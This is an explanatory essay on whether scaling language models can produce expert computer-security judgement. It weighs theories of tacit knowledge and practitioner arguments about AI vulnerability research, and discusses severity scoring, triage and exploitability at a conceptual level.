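# Whether scaling AI models can produce expert security judgement: the argument from experience and the evidence

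## What security judgement is and how models are trained

Computer security is the work of stopping people from misusing software, networks and the data on them. Most attacks depend on a weakness, such as a mistake in a program, a careless setting or a rule that somebody can get round. Large organisations hear of more possible weaknesses than they can fix, and their monitoring systems raise more alarms than their staff can investigate, so much of the work is deciding what deserves attention. Security judgement means deciding, on incomplete evidence, whether a weakness or event is real, how much it matters in a given setting, and what to do about it.

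Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do parts of this work, and people disagree about how much of it they will eventually be able to do. Some hold that experts form their judgement from cases they have handled, and that no amount of text can replace those cases. Others expect larger models to reach expert judgement without them. A third group thinks experience is necessary but expects machines to gather their own. The dispute is hard to follow without separating the tasks that security judgement covers, because they differ in what the expert must know and in how soon anyone learns whether the expert was right.

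### The tasks

Someone looking for flaws works from the source code, or from the finished program if the source is secret. They also draw on knowledge of bug classes, which are known families of flaws with a shared cause. A standard example is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory (a buffer) for some input, copies in more than fits, and overwrites whatever was next to it. Checking a claimed overflow often takes only minutes, because a tester can give the program an over-long input and see whether it crashes. A claim that a program has no flaws left is settled only if someone later finds one.

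Exploitability is whether an attacker could use a flaw in the system as it actually runs, and many real flaws are not exploitable. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), produced by a working group the agency facilitated, sorts the reasons into five: the faulty component is absent from the product, the component is present without the faulty code, the faulty code never runs, an attacker has no way to influence it, or a built-in protection blocks the attack. For instance, Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the OpenSSL library, did not affect programs that used the library only to generate random numbers, because the flaw was in another part of it. An expert needs the surrounding code and configuration to establish any of this, and a protection that works in one service may not work in another. A working attack proves that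 a flaw is exploitable, but there is no comparable proof that it isn't. The agency treats "not affected" as an assertion by whoever wrote it, which the customer may accept or reject, and largely does not consider attacks that chain several flaws together.

Triage means sorting reports or alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations use software to reduce the events to a number that people can review. Analysts then weigh what remains against threat reports, equipment inventories and known false alarms. Some incidents are easy to spot, while others take deep technical knowledge and experience. Analysts who pass on a false alarm usually hear about it soon from whoever investigates,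 but those who dismiss a real one may not find out until the damage shows months later, if at all.

Rating severity means giving a flaw a score, usually from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The software's producer sets a base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case with no protections in place. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue, also rates only these base characteristics and leaves its users to rate those that depend on their own organisation. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk. When a published flaw comes with no details, NVD staff assume the worst and assign it a 10.

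The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from CVSS SIG, the group that maintains the scale, includes a worked example of how much a flaw's setting can change its score. A flaw that gives a remote attacker complete control of a network device starts at 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall, which filters network traffic, lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a system that recognises and blocks the attack lowers it to 7.7. Unless the user records otherwise, the score is also based on attackers having a working exploit, although known exploits exist for only three to five per cent of catalogued flaws. The facts for these adjustments come from threat reports and the organisation's own records. No later event confirms that 8.7 was right, so the easiest check is whether another trained rater, given the same facts, gives the same score.

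Assessing an organisation's risk requires judging how much an attacker could harm that organisation by exploiting a flaw, as well as understanding the flaw itself. CISA publishes a decision tree for ranking repairs by this impact, and much of the information needed for such a decision has nothing to do with code. *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, guidance from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lets a firewall rule change a system's exposure from "open" to "controlled" if the organisation also properly controls changes to its rules. Better fraud insurance can reduce the potential financial loss. The expert therefore needs contracts, budgets and a sense of which services the business cannot do without. Experts get very poor feedback on these decisions because, if nobody attacks, a wise decision to leave a flaw unrepaired looks the same as a lucky one.

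Responders to an incident must also make decisions under time pressure. Nelson and colleagues suggest that they rank incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, what has happened to its data, how far the attacker has got and how readily the organisation can recover. Some aims conflict, since shutting the attacker out restores service sooner but watching for a time gives a better picture of what the attacker has reached. Estimating the size of the incident is often among the hardest parts, and a superficial search can leave an intruder active indefinitely on unmonitored machines. Some consequences appear within hours, and recovery often takes weeks or months, but responders never see how the strategy they rejected would have turned out. The NIST guidance no longer covers the practical details of incident response, on the grounds that they change too often and vary too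 much between organisations for a single static document.

### One flaw in two deployments

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gives an example that involves most of these tasks. In *New Myths for Old*, an April 2026 post on the blog of CERIAS, the university's security research centre, he contrasts a wrong buffer length in code that receives only validated input with one in a service that outsiders can reach. He says a language model does not distinguish between the two.

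In the example, a function sets aside 256 bytes for a customer's name but will copy in up to 512. In the sheltered deployment, another program checks every name first and rejects anything over 100 bytes, so the overflow cannot happen. In the exposed deployment, the function runs in a service on the open internet with no such check, and a stranger can send it 512 bytes of their choosing. The faulty code is the same in both, but the sheltered deployment can probably wait for the next routine release, while the exposed one may need a repair the same night. To tell them apart, someone needs several pieces of information that are found in different places.

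| What someone must know | Where the knowledge sits |
|---|---|
| Whether the copied length can exceed the buffer | The function's source code |
| Whether the check covers every route to the function, including bulk imports and old interfaces | The calling code, often in other repositories; sometimes only the memory of whoever wrote it |
| What limit the check enforces in the version now running | The deployed configuration |
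| Whether outsiders can reach the service | Firewall rules, network maps, the equipment database |
| Whether the firewall rule will still be there next month | Change records and the habits of the network team |
| Whether memory protections would make an attack unreliable | Compiler settings and the operating system |
| What data the service holds, and what stops if it fails | The asset register, contracts, the managers who depend on it |
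| Whether attackers already exploit the flaw | Public catalogues and threat reports |

Only the information in the top row comes with the function itself. Most of the other rows contain local knowledge, meaning facts about one organisation or system that outsiders lack. Written records of these facts are imperfect. CVSS SIG members concede that a typical equipment database is far from fully accurate, and they recommend validating a protection before lowering a score because of it.

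A brilliant consultant given only the function could not tell the two deployments apart either. But the consultant has experiential knowledge, which comes from handling particular cases and seeing how they turned out. For example, the consultant might suspect that the nightly import job skips the check, because import jobs elsewhere have skipped it before. It matters a good deal whether a model lacks local facts or experiential knowledge, because an organisation can provide many of its local facts in an afternoon, but nobody can pass on twenty years of experience with import jobs that way.

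### How experts come to recognise a case

Psychologists have a theory of where such a suspicion comes from. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Gary Klein its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition: the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Klein found, in studies of fire commanders, that they usually did not compare options. They thought of one plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if it failed in their imagination.

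Knowledge of this sort is often tacit, meaning that a person uses it but has not put it into words, or cannot. Nurses in a neonatal intensive-care unit could spot infants with developing infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The cues then became the basis of a training programme for new nurses. Tacit knowledge can therefore sometimes be written down, though in this case researchers had to draw it out of the nurses first.

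Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had enough chance to learn those regularities through prolonged practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Poker is regular enough, because skill improves the odds even though it can't guarantee any one hand. Long-range political forecasting is too irregular for even experienced forecasters to develop reliable intuition. Feedback can also mislead. In an example they borrow, an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to confirm them. His predictions came true because his unwashed hands spread the disease.

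An expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. A profession can also meet them for some tasks and not others. Auditors, for example, may be expert on accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. Security may follow the same pattern, because its tasks differ in how reliably practitioners find out whether they were right, but only evidence about practitioners can settle whether they meet the conditions.

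### How models are trained

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed it an enormous body of text and code, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

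where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Security advisories, repairs to code, textbooks and accounts of old attacks all appear in such text, so the model picks up much of what experts have written. What they left out it can only infer, if at all, from traces in what they put in.

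In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people's ratings, another model or an automatic test. If the task is to overflow the buffer in the example, developers can run the program on the model's input, award a point if it crashes, and repeat this over thousands of programs. Scoring a decision to leave the sheltered deployment unrepaired until spring is much harder, because nobody can repeat the same winter with a different decision. The CERIAS post describes language models as statistical interpolation from a fixed training set. That description fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts produce material that no person had written.

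Neither stage normally includes private details of the organisation that later uses the model. The model has to get those from its context, which is the information it receives while it works, such as a question, source files, firewall rules or the output of commands it may run. Context does not change the model's parameters, so the model starts its next job without that information unless the surrounding software stores notes and supplies them again. Given only the faulty function, a model has no basis for treating the two deployments differently. If its context also includes the calling code and the firewall rules, it has much of the information in the table, but it still has to identify which details matter and which records may be wrong.

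Developers can also let a model use more computing power on an answer. The model may write out a longer chain of intermediate reasoning, use more tools, or make many separate attempts from which a checker picks the best. Repeated attempts help a lot when a test can identify a success, as when a model tries a hundred times to crash a program and needs to succeed only once. If the model is instead giving opinions about risk, with no test to check them, someone still has to choose among many plausible answers.

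### What "scaling" and "expert-level" can mean

Claims about whether scaling will produce expert judgement often conflate three kinds of scaling. Scaling pretraining means using more computing power to train a model with more parameters on more text, which increases what it can learn from written records. Scaling reinforcement learning means having the model make more attempts at more tasks, which lets it learn from the outcomes of its own actions, but only on tasks that developers know how to score. Scaling the computing power used for each answer gives the model longer to work through its context and, if it has tools, lets it fetch more context, all without further training.

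The difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning affects how to interpret the evidence. If a larger pretraining run doesn't improve triage, more reinforcement learning still might. And a model that became good at finding flaws through a million practice attacks is weak evidence that text alone is enough.

"Expert-level" is just as vague. It can mean knowing what experts know, such as which functions are unsafe or what a given network port is for. An examination measures this knowledge, but a model could get full marks and still treat the two deployments alike.

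It can also mean matching experts' decisions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI-written answers about the news, a field far from security. They interviewed specialists about how they assess such answers, turned the reasoning into written standards, and built automated judges to apply them. The judge for neutrality reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive labels that were right with the share of actual positives it found; 1 is perfect.) The team was testing its own method, so the result deserves some caution. The score also counts every departure from the consensus as an error, even if the judge was right and the experts were wrong.

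The most demanding sense is matching or beating experts' results, and a system that imitates an expert's decisions can get better results than the expert. Kahneman and Klein recount a 1970 study by the psychologist Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. The patients already had independent diagnoses. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's decisions, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time and the clinician did not. Goldberg could see this only because he had the independent diagnoses to compare against. For a buffer overflow, a crash provides an independent check. The decision to leave the sheltered deployment alone until spring usually has no such check, so a claim of expert-level performance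 on it will in practice mean agreement with experts.

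## The case that experience cannot be replaced by text

People who doubt that larger models will reach expert security judgement usually start from how the experts got theirs. At full strength the argument has four steps:

1. Expert judgement depends on experiential knowledge of particular cases.
2. Experts never write down much of what they learn from those cases, and what they do write often loses the part that mattered.
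3. A model trained on a large body of text has only the written part.
4. A larger model, or one trained on more text of the same kind, therefore still lacks the rest.

This argument can hold even if models are good at security. A model could accurately describe and analyse every published flaw and still lack an experienced engineer's knowledge. Two practitioners who made this argument in 2026 concede that AI tools are good at finding flaws.

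### The argument as practitioners make it

In his April post for CERIAS, Spafford describes a senior engineer who can tell which of two systems will cope with a given failure. He says this judgement may take years to build, through responding to incidents, taking part in post-mortems (reviews held after something goes wrong) and watching the same problems recur in different forms. He grants that AI tools are good at finding flaws, and adds that decades of rushed releases have left many flaws to find. But he thinks telling real risk from noise still takes operational experience.

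The post is an opinion piece, and Spafford tests no model on the decisions he has in mind. He cites a 2006 post by Pascal Meunier, who argued that practices "based on experience" are brittle because intelligent adversaries invent new attacks. Spafford says this describes a language model almost word for word, but it describes an engineer who relies on past incidents almost as well. His argument therefore holds only if experience also teaches people to handle cases that resemble none they have seen before.

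*The Cartographer's Advantage* (van der Baan, 2026) makes a stronger claim. Steven van der Baan works for NCC Group, which sells security testing by humans, so his employer has a commercial interest in his conclusion. His main example is a business logic flaw, a weakness in the rules a system should enforce. A tester he knows spent three days on an online shop after automated scanners and an AI-assisted testing tool had found nothing serious. The checkout felt wrong to her, and she kept going back to it even though she could not point to a technical fault. On the third day she found that a customer who entered a coupon code at a certain point while abandoning the cart got a 15 per cent discount that compounded. Ten rounds would cut a $100 order to about $20. Three teams had built the cart over four years, and nobody had tested how their assumptions fitted together.

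Van der Baan explains the case with the philosopher Alfred Korzybski's remark that a map is not the territory it represents. He treats vulnerability databases and archives of old attacks as a model's maps, and says they omit flaws that exist only in one shop's checkout, attacks that chain several minor flaws, the risk a flaw poses to a particular organisation, how employees respond to a con artist, and whole classes of flaw that nobody has discovered yet. He calls this gap "structural" rather than a temporary limitation of current AI.

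The coupon case supports a weaker claim than this. It is an anecdote about an unnamed tester, and van der Baan does not say which AI tool missed the flaw or whether anyone tried a better one. More importantly, the tester had no prior record of the flaw either. Experience may have helped her decide where to look, but she found the flaw by using the shop for three days. A model confined to vulnerability databases could not have done that, but one that can send requests to the checkout can interact with the same system she did. Van der Baan anticipates this reply and answers that such a model still reasons from within its training, and that truly new discoveries need someone with real stakes and real creativity. But people also reason from representations they formed on earlier cases, so if the gap between a representation and the real system were enough to prevent discovery, the tester would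 not have found the flaw either.

Neither writer explains why experience should resist being written down. Dean De Beer, co-founder of the security company Command Zero, says more in Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity*. He writes that senior analysts may connect a financial anomaly, a network event and a building-access log before they can say why. He attributes this to a library of patterns built over thousands of cases, each of which corrected the analyst a little, and he thinks documentation alone cannot give an analyst that library. His explanation is close to Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition as recognition. But he also writes that analysts can encode their judgement back into the AI systems they work with. Both claims can be true only if some of that judgement can be put into a form a machine can use and some cannot.

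### Knowledge that people cannot tell

Philosophers and sociologists have studied this division much longer than security practitioners. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, starts from the fact that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. He explains this by separating what a person attends to from what the person relies on. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements. Someone who attends to the movements instead will ride badly or not at all.

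Polanyi thinks recognition has the same structure. A textbook's list of symptoms is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Doctors and insect taxonomists, he says, "acquire much diagnostic knowledge that they could not learn from books". This is the part of Polanyi's argument that matters for security, because an analyst looking at a suspicious alert is much more like the doctor than the cyclist.

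Polanyi also had experimental evidence. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which ones they were, they named the wrong ones. They had knowledge that they could not report, although the experimenters could report it because they had chosen the syllables. Polanyi accepts that an observer can sometimes identify what a skilled person relies on. He thinks motion studies can pick out some of the movements in a skill and help with training, but are always incomplete because the learner must still discover how to coordinate the movements.

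He argues similarly that a teacher's instructions leave a gap that pupils must bridge by their own intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. This limits what instructions can contain, but leaves open what a learner can work out from them. Human pupils bridge the gap all the time, usually with the help of examples and practice.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins shows how much can be missing from what experts publish. His example is the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating, which physicists express as a quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere could get above about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and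 a Russian colleague then came to work in their laboratory. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

Part of what they had needed was already in print. The Russians' book said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also showed a very short suspension, in a drawing that readers could easily take as schematic. The Glasgow team learned in person how much these details mattered and how much patience the work took. Their visitor would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed a result. This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, since competent readers could not do the experiment from a text that contained several of the right facts.

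Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass between scientists through personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves, or what journals have no room to print.
- Mismatched salience occurs when the writer does not realise that the reader needs to be told something and the reader does not know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge has to be shown, because words and pictures do not convey it. The right amount of grease on the thread was partly of this kind.
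- Unrecognised knowledge is something people do without noticing that it matters.
- Uncognised knowledge covers abilities such as forming acceptable sentences in one's own language, which people exercise without knowing how.

Only the last of these might be permanently impossible to put into words, and Collins leaves open whether it is. He found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) uses three broader categories. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language, and individuals draw on it by living among people who share it.

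### Four reasons why experience may be missing from text

The second step of the argument, that much experience is missing from text, comes without an explanation. There are at least four possible reasons, and they lead to different conclusions about what scaling can do.

Often nobody has recorded the experience. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. People who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. The group with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. Others copied this arrangement without knowing why it helped. Physicists later explained it in terms of the lead's inductance, and after that anyone could read about it.

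When records of this sort are missing, a model can still learn the trick later, once someone has written it down. Collins and Thorne add that a developing field keeps producing new unwritten practice, so the written record never catches up. They explain the seeming improvement in models' intelligence the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, and about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new text about the puzzle or to corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. Their explanation is possible, but an improved score on one puzzle cannot establish it. For security, the length of the delay matters as much as its existence. A delay of several months could be disastrous when a new attack appears, but it hardly matters for buffer overflows, which people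 have been writing about for decades.

Experience may also be secret. Companies seldom want to publish how an intruder got in, and attackers have good reason to keep undocumented exploit techniques to themselves. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) points out that Collins counts secrets as tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships. The people who hold a secret could write it down and give it to a model if they wished. Secrecy therefore gives an advantage to whoever has access to the records. A model that a large security company trained on its own incident files might have more of this experience than any one of its analysts, while a public model might have none.

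Other knowledge is missing because it concerns only one organisation. Spafford's engineer, who knows which system can tolerate a failure, has this local knowledge. Spafford says that no language model has access to the context such judgements require. That is true of a model that sees only the code, but an organisation can give a model its network maps and repair history, as it would a new employee. More pretraining will not help, because the facts are not in any public text and may soon change. The model needs better context instead, and providing it is a practical problem that is sometimes hard, especially if the only person who remembers the facts has left.

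This leaves experience that nobody can put into words, the only one of the four that could be a limit in principle. Somatic knowledge has little bearing on reading code or ranking repairs. But Patel and Weinbaum argue in *When machines judge without knowing* that human judgement in security is embodied, drawing on perception, emotion, and the ability to reflect and decide not to act. They offer no data for this. Much of their case is about who should be held responsible for a bad decision, which would remain a question even if the model's decisions were excellent.

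Collective knowledge is a better candidate for what text cannot replace. In a study that Collins and Thorne revisit, Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the accepted design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations. The physicists still chose not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a familiar type of crank attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. Security teams have a similar problem when they decide which of many well-written vulnerability reports deserve an expert's time.

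Yet Collins and Thorne do not treat this as a barrier to all machines. They think models may soon learn from speech, and they can imagine one picking up understanding from conversations inside an expert community. But they doubt it would learn enough without the broader apprenticeship physicists go through first, and they think training on uncontrolled speech would be dangerous. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Stephen Turner questions whether the knowledge is collective at all, objecting that Collins's evidence concerns only social interactions between people. If Turner is right, detailed records of those interactions might preserve more of the knowledge than Collins's theory suggests.

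Speaking a language is Collins's standard example of knowledge that nobody can fully state, and in 2001 he wrote that people could pass on such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models are a more direct difficulty for the argument, because they now write fluent sentences after training on text, although nobody has given them a complete set of rules. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges that these systems come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, and he has changed his criticism accordingly. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, goes further and argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. That sense is narrower than Collins's, so her argument does not show that a model can acquire an analyst's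 intuition. But speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state, and a model can learn from their sentences. Text is an absolute limit only if the knowledge is impossible to state and also leaves too little trace in what people write for a model to learn it.

### How analysts learn, and what researchers could write down

Fieldwork in security teams gives some idea of which of these reasons matter in practice. In the most recent study, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the company's systems and investigates alerts. The students stayed for about six months in the second half of 2025. Everyone worked remotely, so the students joined video meetings, watched shared screens, questioned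 analysts after demonstrations and did some of the work themselves. The 18 participants included the SOC's director, the company's chief information security officer and members of neighbouring teams.

The students found that analysts moved between several systems to complete one task and matched up the systems' contents by hand. With the analysts, they built three tools around a language model. One wrote queries to search the company's logs. Another looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the monitoring system and drafted emails to their owners. The third turned the evidence from an incident into a report on what had happened, its probable cause and what to do next. All three relied on the team's documents for context. Software searched a store of these documents and gave the model the most relevant ones along with the analyst's request.

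The first version of the query tool used examples from the monitoring vendor's website, plus one that the students had written after investigating an alert about repeated failed logins. Queries that did not draw on the students' example were worse, and the analysts complained. The SOC director later told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. This took time because they were already busy, but they used the tool more often afterwards. A few written examples from practice had apparently given the model something that the vendor's public documentation could not.

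Hahn and colleagues say that working with the analysts made tacit knowledge explicit, and to some extent it did. The students had to do the job before they knew what to write down, and their notes included ways of working that the company had not documented. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, which people can describe once someone makes the effort. One of the paper's examples is weaker, because the analysts in it said they wanted to reduce delays in communicating with users, which they could already put into words.

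There is much less evidence that the tools captured how an experienced analyst recognises a false alarm. The model worked from playbooks, sample queries, logs and incident reports, and the reports were scarce because the team wrote formal accounts of root causes only after severe incidents. Analysts suggested a tool that would find an earlier occurrence of the same alert and show how the team had handled it, and another that would estimate the probability that an alert was false. These ideas come closest to capturing what analysts learn from experience, but neither was among the three tools the students built.

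The study also cannot show whether the tools improved anyone's judgement, because Hahn and colleagues ran no controlled test of performance. They relied on observed use and what analysts told them. One new recruit reported regularly starting investigations with the root-cause tool and thought it could help train others. The tool may have passed on some useful experience, or newcomers may be grateful for any starting point. The students also had to use a small model, with seven billion parameters, on a share of one graphics processor. A much larger model might have made better use of the same notes, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of scaling.

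Hahn and colleagues built on ethnographies by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, who studied several security operations centres (SOCs) over three and a half years. According to Hahn and colleagues, the earlier team found that tensions between tools, procedures and the organisation's expectations shaped the analysts' work. Sundaramurthy's team concluded that to improve a SOC, researchers need to work inside it and understand what its analysts know but have not stated. In their method, researchers learn the work from analysts, put what they have learned into words and then build it into a tool.

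These studies support the claim that analysts learn a great deal on the job that is missing from manuals, but give less support to the claim that manuals could never include it. In the 2026 study, lack of time, confidentiality and sparse record-keeping explain many of the gaps. One analyst welcomed the tools because staff could not put company alerts into ChatGPT.

### Whether experience is the only route

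Even if every good security expert learned from experience, and much of that experience will never appear in text, the argument must also assume that only such experience can produce the same judgement. This assumption is the weakest step, because there may be ways to acquire an ability other than the way people do.

The best-known warning against this kind of argument comes from chess. As Collins recounts in his 2024 article, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster, and he was wrong. Dreyfus argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way they cannot fully explain, while computers could only calculate moves and countermoves, which multiply too quickly for any computer to follow them all to the end of the game. Computers won without seeing the board as grandmasters do. They needed only to calculate a little further ahead than before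 and combine this with rough estimates of who was winning. Collins defends Dreyfus on the grounds that this surprised everyone and that he had argued from what people knew at the time, but anyone who is wrong about security judgement today could be defended in the same way.

The Glasgow team succeeded through personal contact, but even in the sapphire case this was evidently not the only way to succeed. An American group measured high Qs in glass by a completely different method, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian sapphire result, using a tungsten wire.

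Collins's wider research also weakens the idea that experts must have handled the cases themselves. He and his colleagues hold that someone who talks with practitioners for long enough can become indistinguishable from them in a test of conversation, without doing the practical work. Collins came to understand gravitational-wave physics this way over some 45 years, though he and Thorne maintain that he still lacks something the physicists have because he never trained in physics as a whole. So conversation can apparently replace much practical work, but not all of it, and on this account it depends on talk that never reaches a model's training text.

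How far the chess example applies to security depends on whether anyone can test the results. Herbert Simon, whose definition of intuition Kahneman and Klein adopted, made a similar point in reply to Polanyi. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a problem needs only a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that identifies a good one. Chuma and colleagues see support for Simon in systems that play Go or prove theorems, where a trained network proposes moves or steps and an exact checker accepts or rejects the result. Nobody can state how the network selects candidates worth trying, so they conclude that the tacit knowledge is now in the machine. Their paper promotes their own commercial memory system, but this observation does not depend on it.

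Some security judgements can be checked against a clear result. A tester can see whether a program crashes, or compare a checkout total with the lowest price the shop intended, provided that someone has stated that price. In these cases a machine may reach the right answer without an expert's experience. Decisions such as leaving a flaw unrepaired until spring have no comparable test, but experts need feedback too. Where they rarely find out whether they were right, it is doubtful how much their experience has taught them, so the lack of a test does not show that human experience is irreplaceable.

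The argument from experience is most convincing between these extremes, where people learn how their decisions turned out but nobody keeps a record that a model could learn from. For example, an analyst investigates an odd burst of traffic at night, phones the owner of the server and hears that it was a backup. The analyst closes the alert as a false alarm and remembers the explanation the next time, but the log shows only that someone closed the alert.

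## The case that scaled models will reach expert judgement

The opposite case starts from how much security experts have already written down. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026), Thomas Ptacek draws on 15 years of finding and exploiting flaws for a living to predict that coding agents will change that work within months. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and act on the results. Ptacek expects a lot of important vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, to consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking it to find unreported flaws.

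### Finding flaws as a search problem

Ptacek says the best exploit developers he knew (an exploit is a working attack on a flaw) had learned in great detail how font libraries arrange memory. Font code handles a lot of data that attackers can control, and once an attacker had corrupted a program's memory, it offered a way to take the program over. He compares this study to a medical student cramming organic chemistry for an exam. The developers had no interest in fonts themselves, but put up with the work because it got them into web browsers, which were valuable targets. Few people learned the insides of duller software, and he thinks this shortage of skilled attention has protected that software about as much as good engineering has.

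Ptacek argues that models will end the shortage. In his account, a large model already encodes how the parts of big programs connect before anyone gives it any context, such as whether the part of Linux that runs virtual machines depends on a particular timer. It also encodes the documented bug classes and the known ways of turning a small memory error into control of a browser. To find a flaw, a researcher matches code against those classes and then works out whether an attacker's input can reach the weak spot in a harmful form. Ptacek regards this as a search problem of the kind models handle best, because the agent doesn't get bored and can test whether it has succeeded, since an exploit either works or fails.

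One of Ptacek's examples is an old flaw in Rails, a framework for building websites. Rails accepted input in a data format called YAML, the YAML code would create any object the input specified, and an attacker could chain the start-up code of those objects together to run commands. These details had existed for a long time before somebody combined them. Ptacek says a model trained on open-source web code has already learned all this, and someone only has to ask it whether an anonymous visitor can take over the site. But the Rails flaw is more than ten years old, and a current model has probably read explanations of it, so the example is less convincing than an unpublished combination would be. Ptacek has better evidence in the work of Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, who found many serious flaws by having a model examine a project's files one at a time and then check its own reports.

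*On LLMs and vulnerability research*, by a security researcher who blogs as devansh, gives a reason to expect success on new combinations too. It claims that many bugs that feel new are familiar ideas combined in an unusual place. People learn to notice these combinations over years, while models can do it because they have seen a huge amount of code and can use computing power to connect the pieces. Van der Baan's coupon flaw, where three teams' assumptions failed to fit together, would be one such bug. Yet devansh thinks "find vulnerabilities in this repo" is a terrible instruction, and that a model does much better if someone gives it a threat model (an account of who might attack and what they could reach) and points it towards the risky code. If so, a person still supplies part of the judgement. Carlini's instructions gave little more than a starting file, so the two accounts disagree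 about how much direction a model needs, and devansh reports no measurements that would settle it.

Ptacek's argument covers finding flaws and proving them exploitable, but not deciding which repairs matter most, and his own forecast makes those decisions harder. He expects attackers with cheap agents to target everything, including routers, printers and hospital equipment that someone has to repair in person. Organisations tolerated weaknesses in such equipment partly because skilled attackers had better targets, and he says they can no longer count on that. Choosing which printers to replace first has no pass-or-fail test. But an analyst who learned over twenty years that attackers ignore printers may now be wrong. Kahneman and Klein's condition that the environment be regular applies to human experts too, and a sudden drop in the cost of attacks would break it.

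### What the bitter lesson implies

Ptacek cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for support. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people knew, such as the structure of a chess position or the shape of the human vocal tract. This helped for a time, but progress flattened, and simpler methods that used far more computation overtook the knowledge-based ones.

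Sutton's chess example recalls Dreyfus's failed prediction. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, even though it did not play the way people do. Sutton writes that researchers who had tried to capture human understanding complained that this was brute force.

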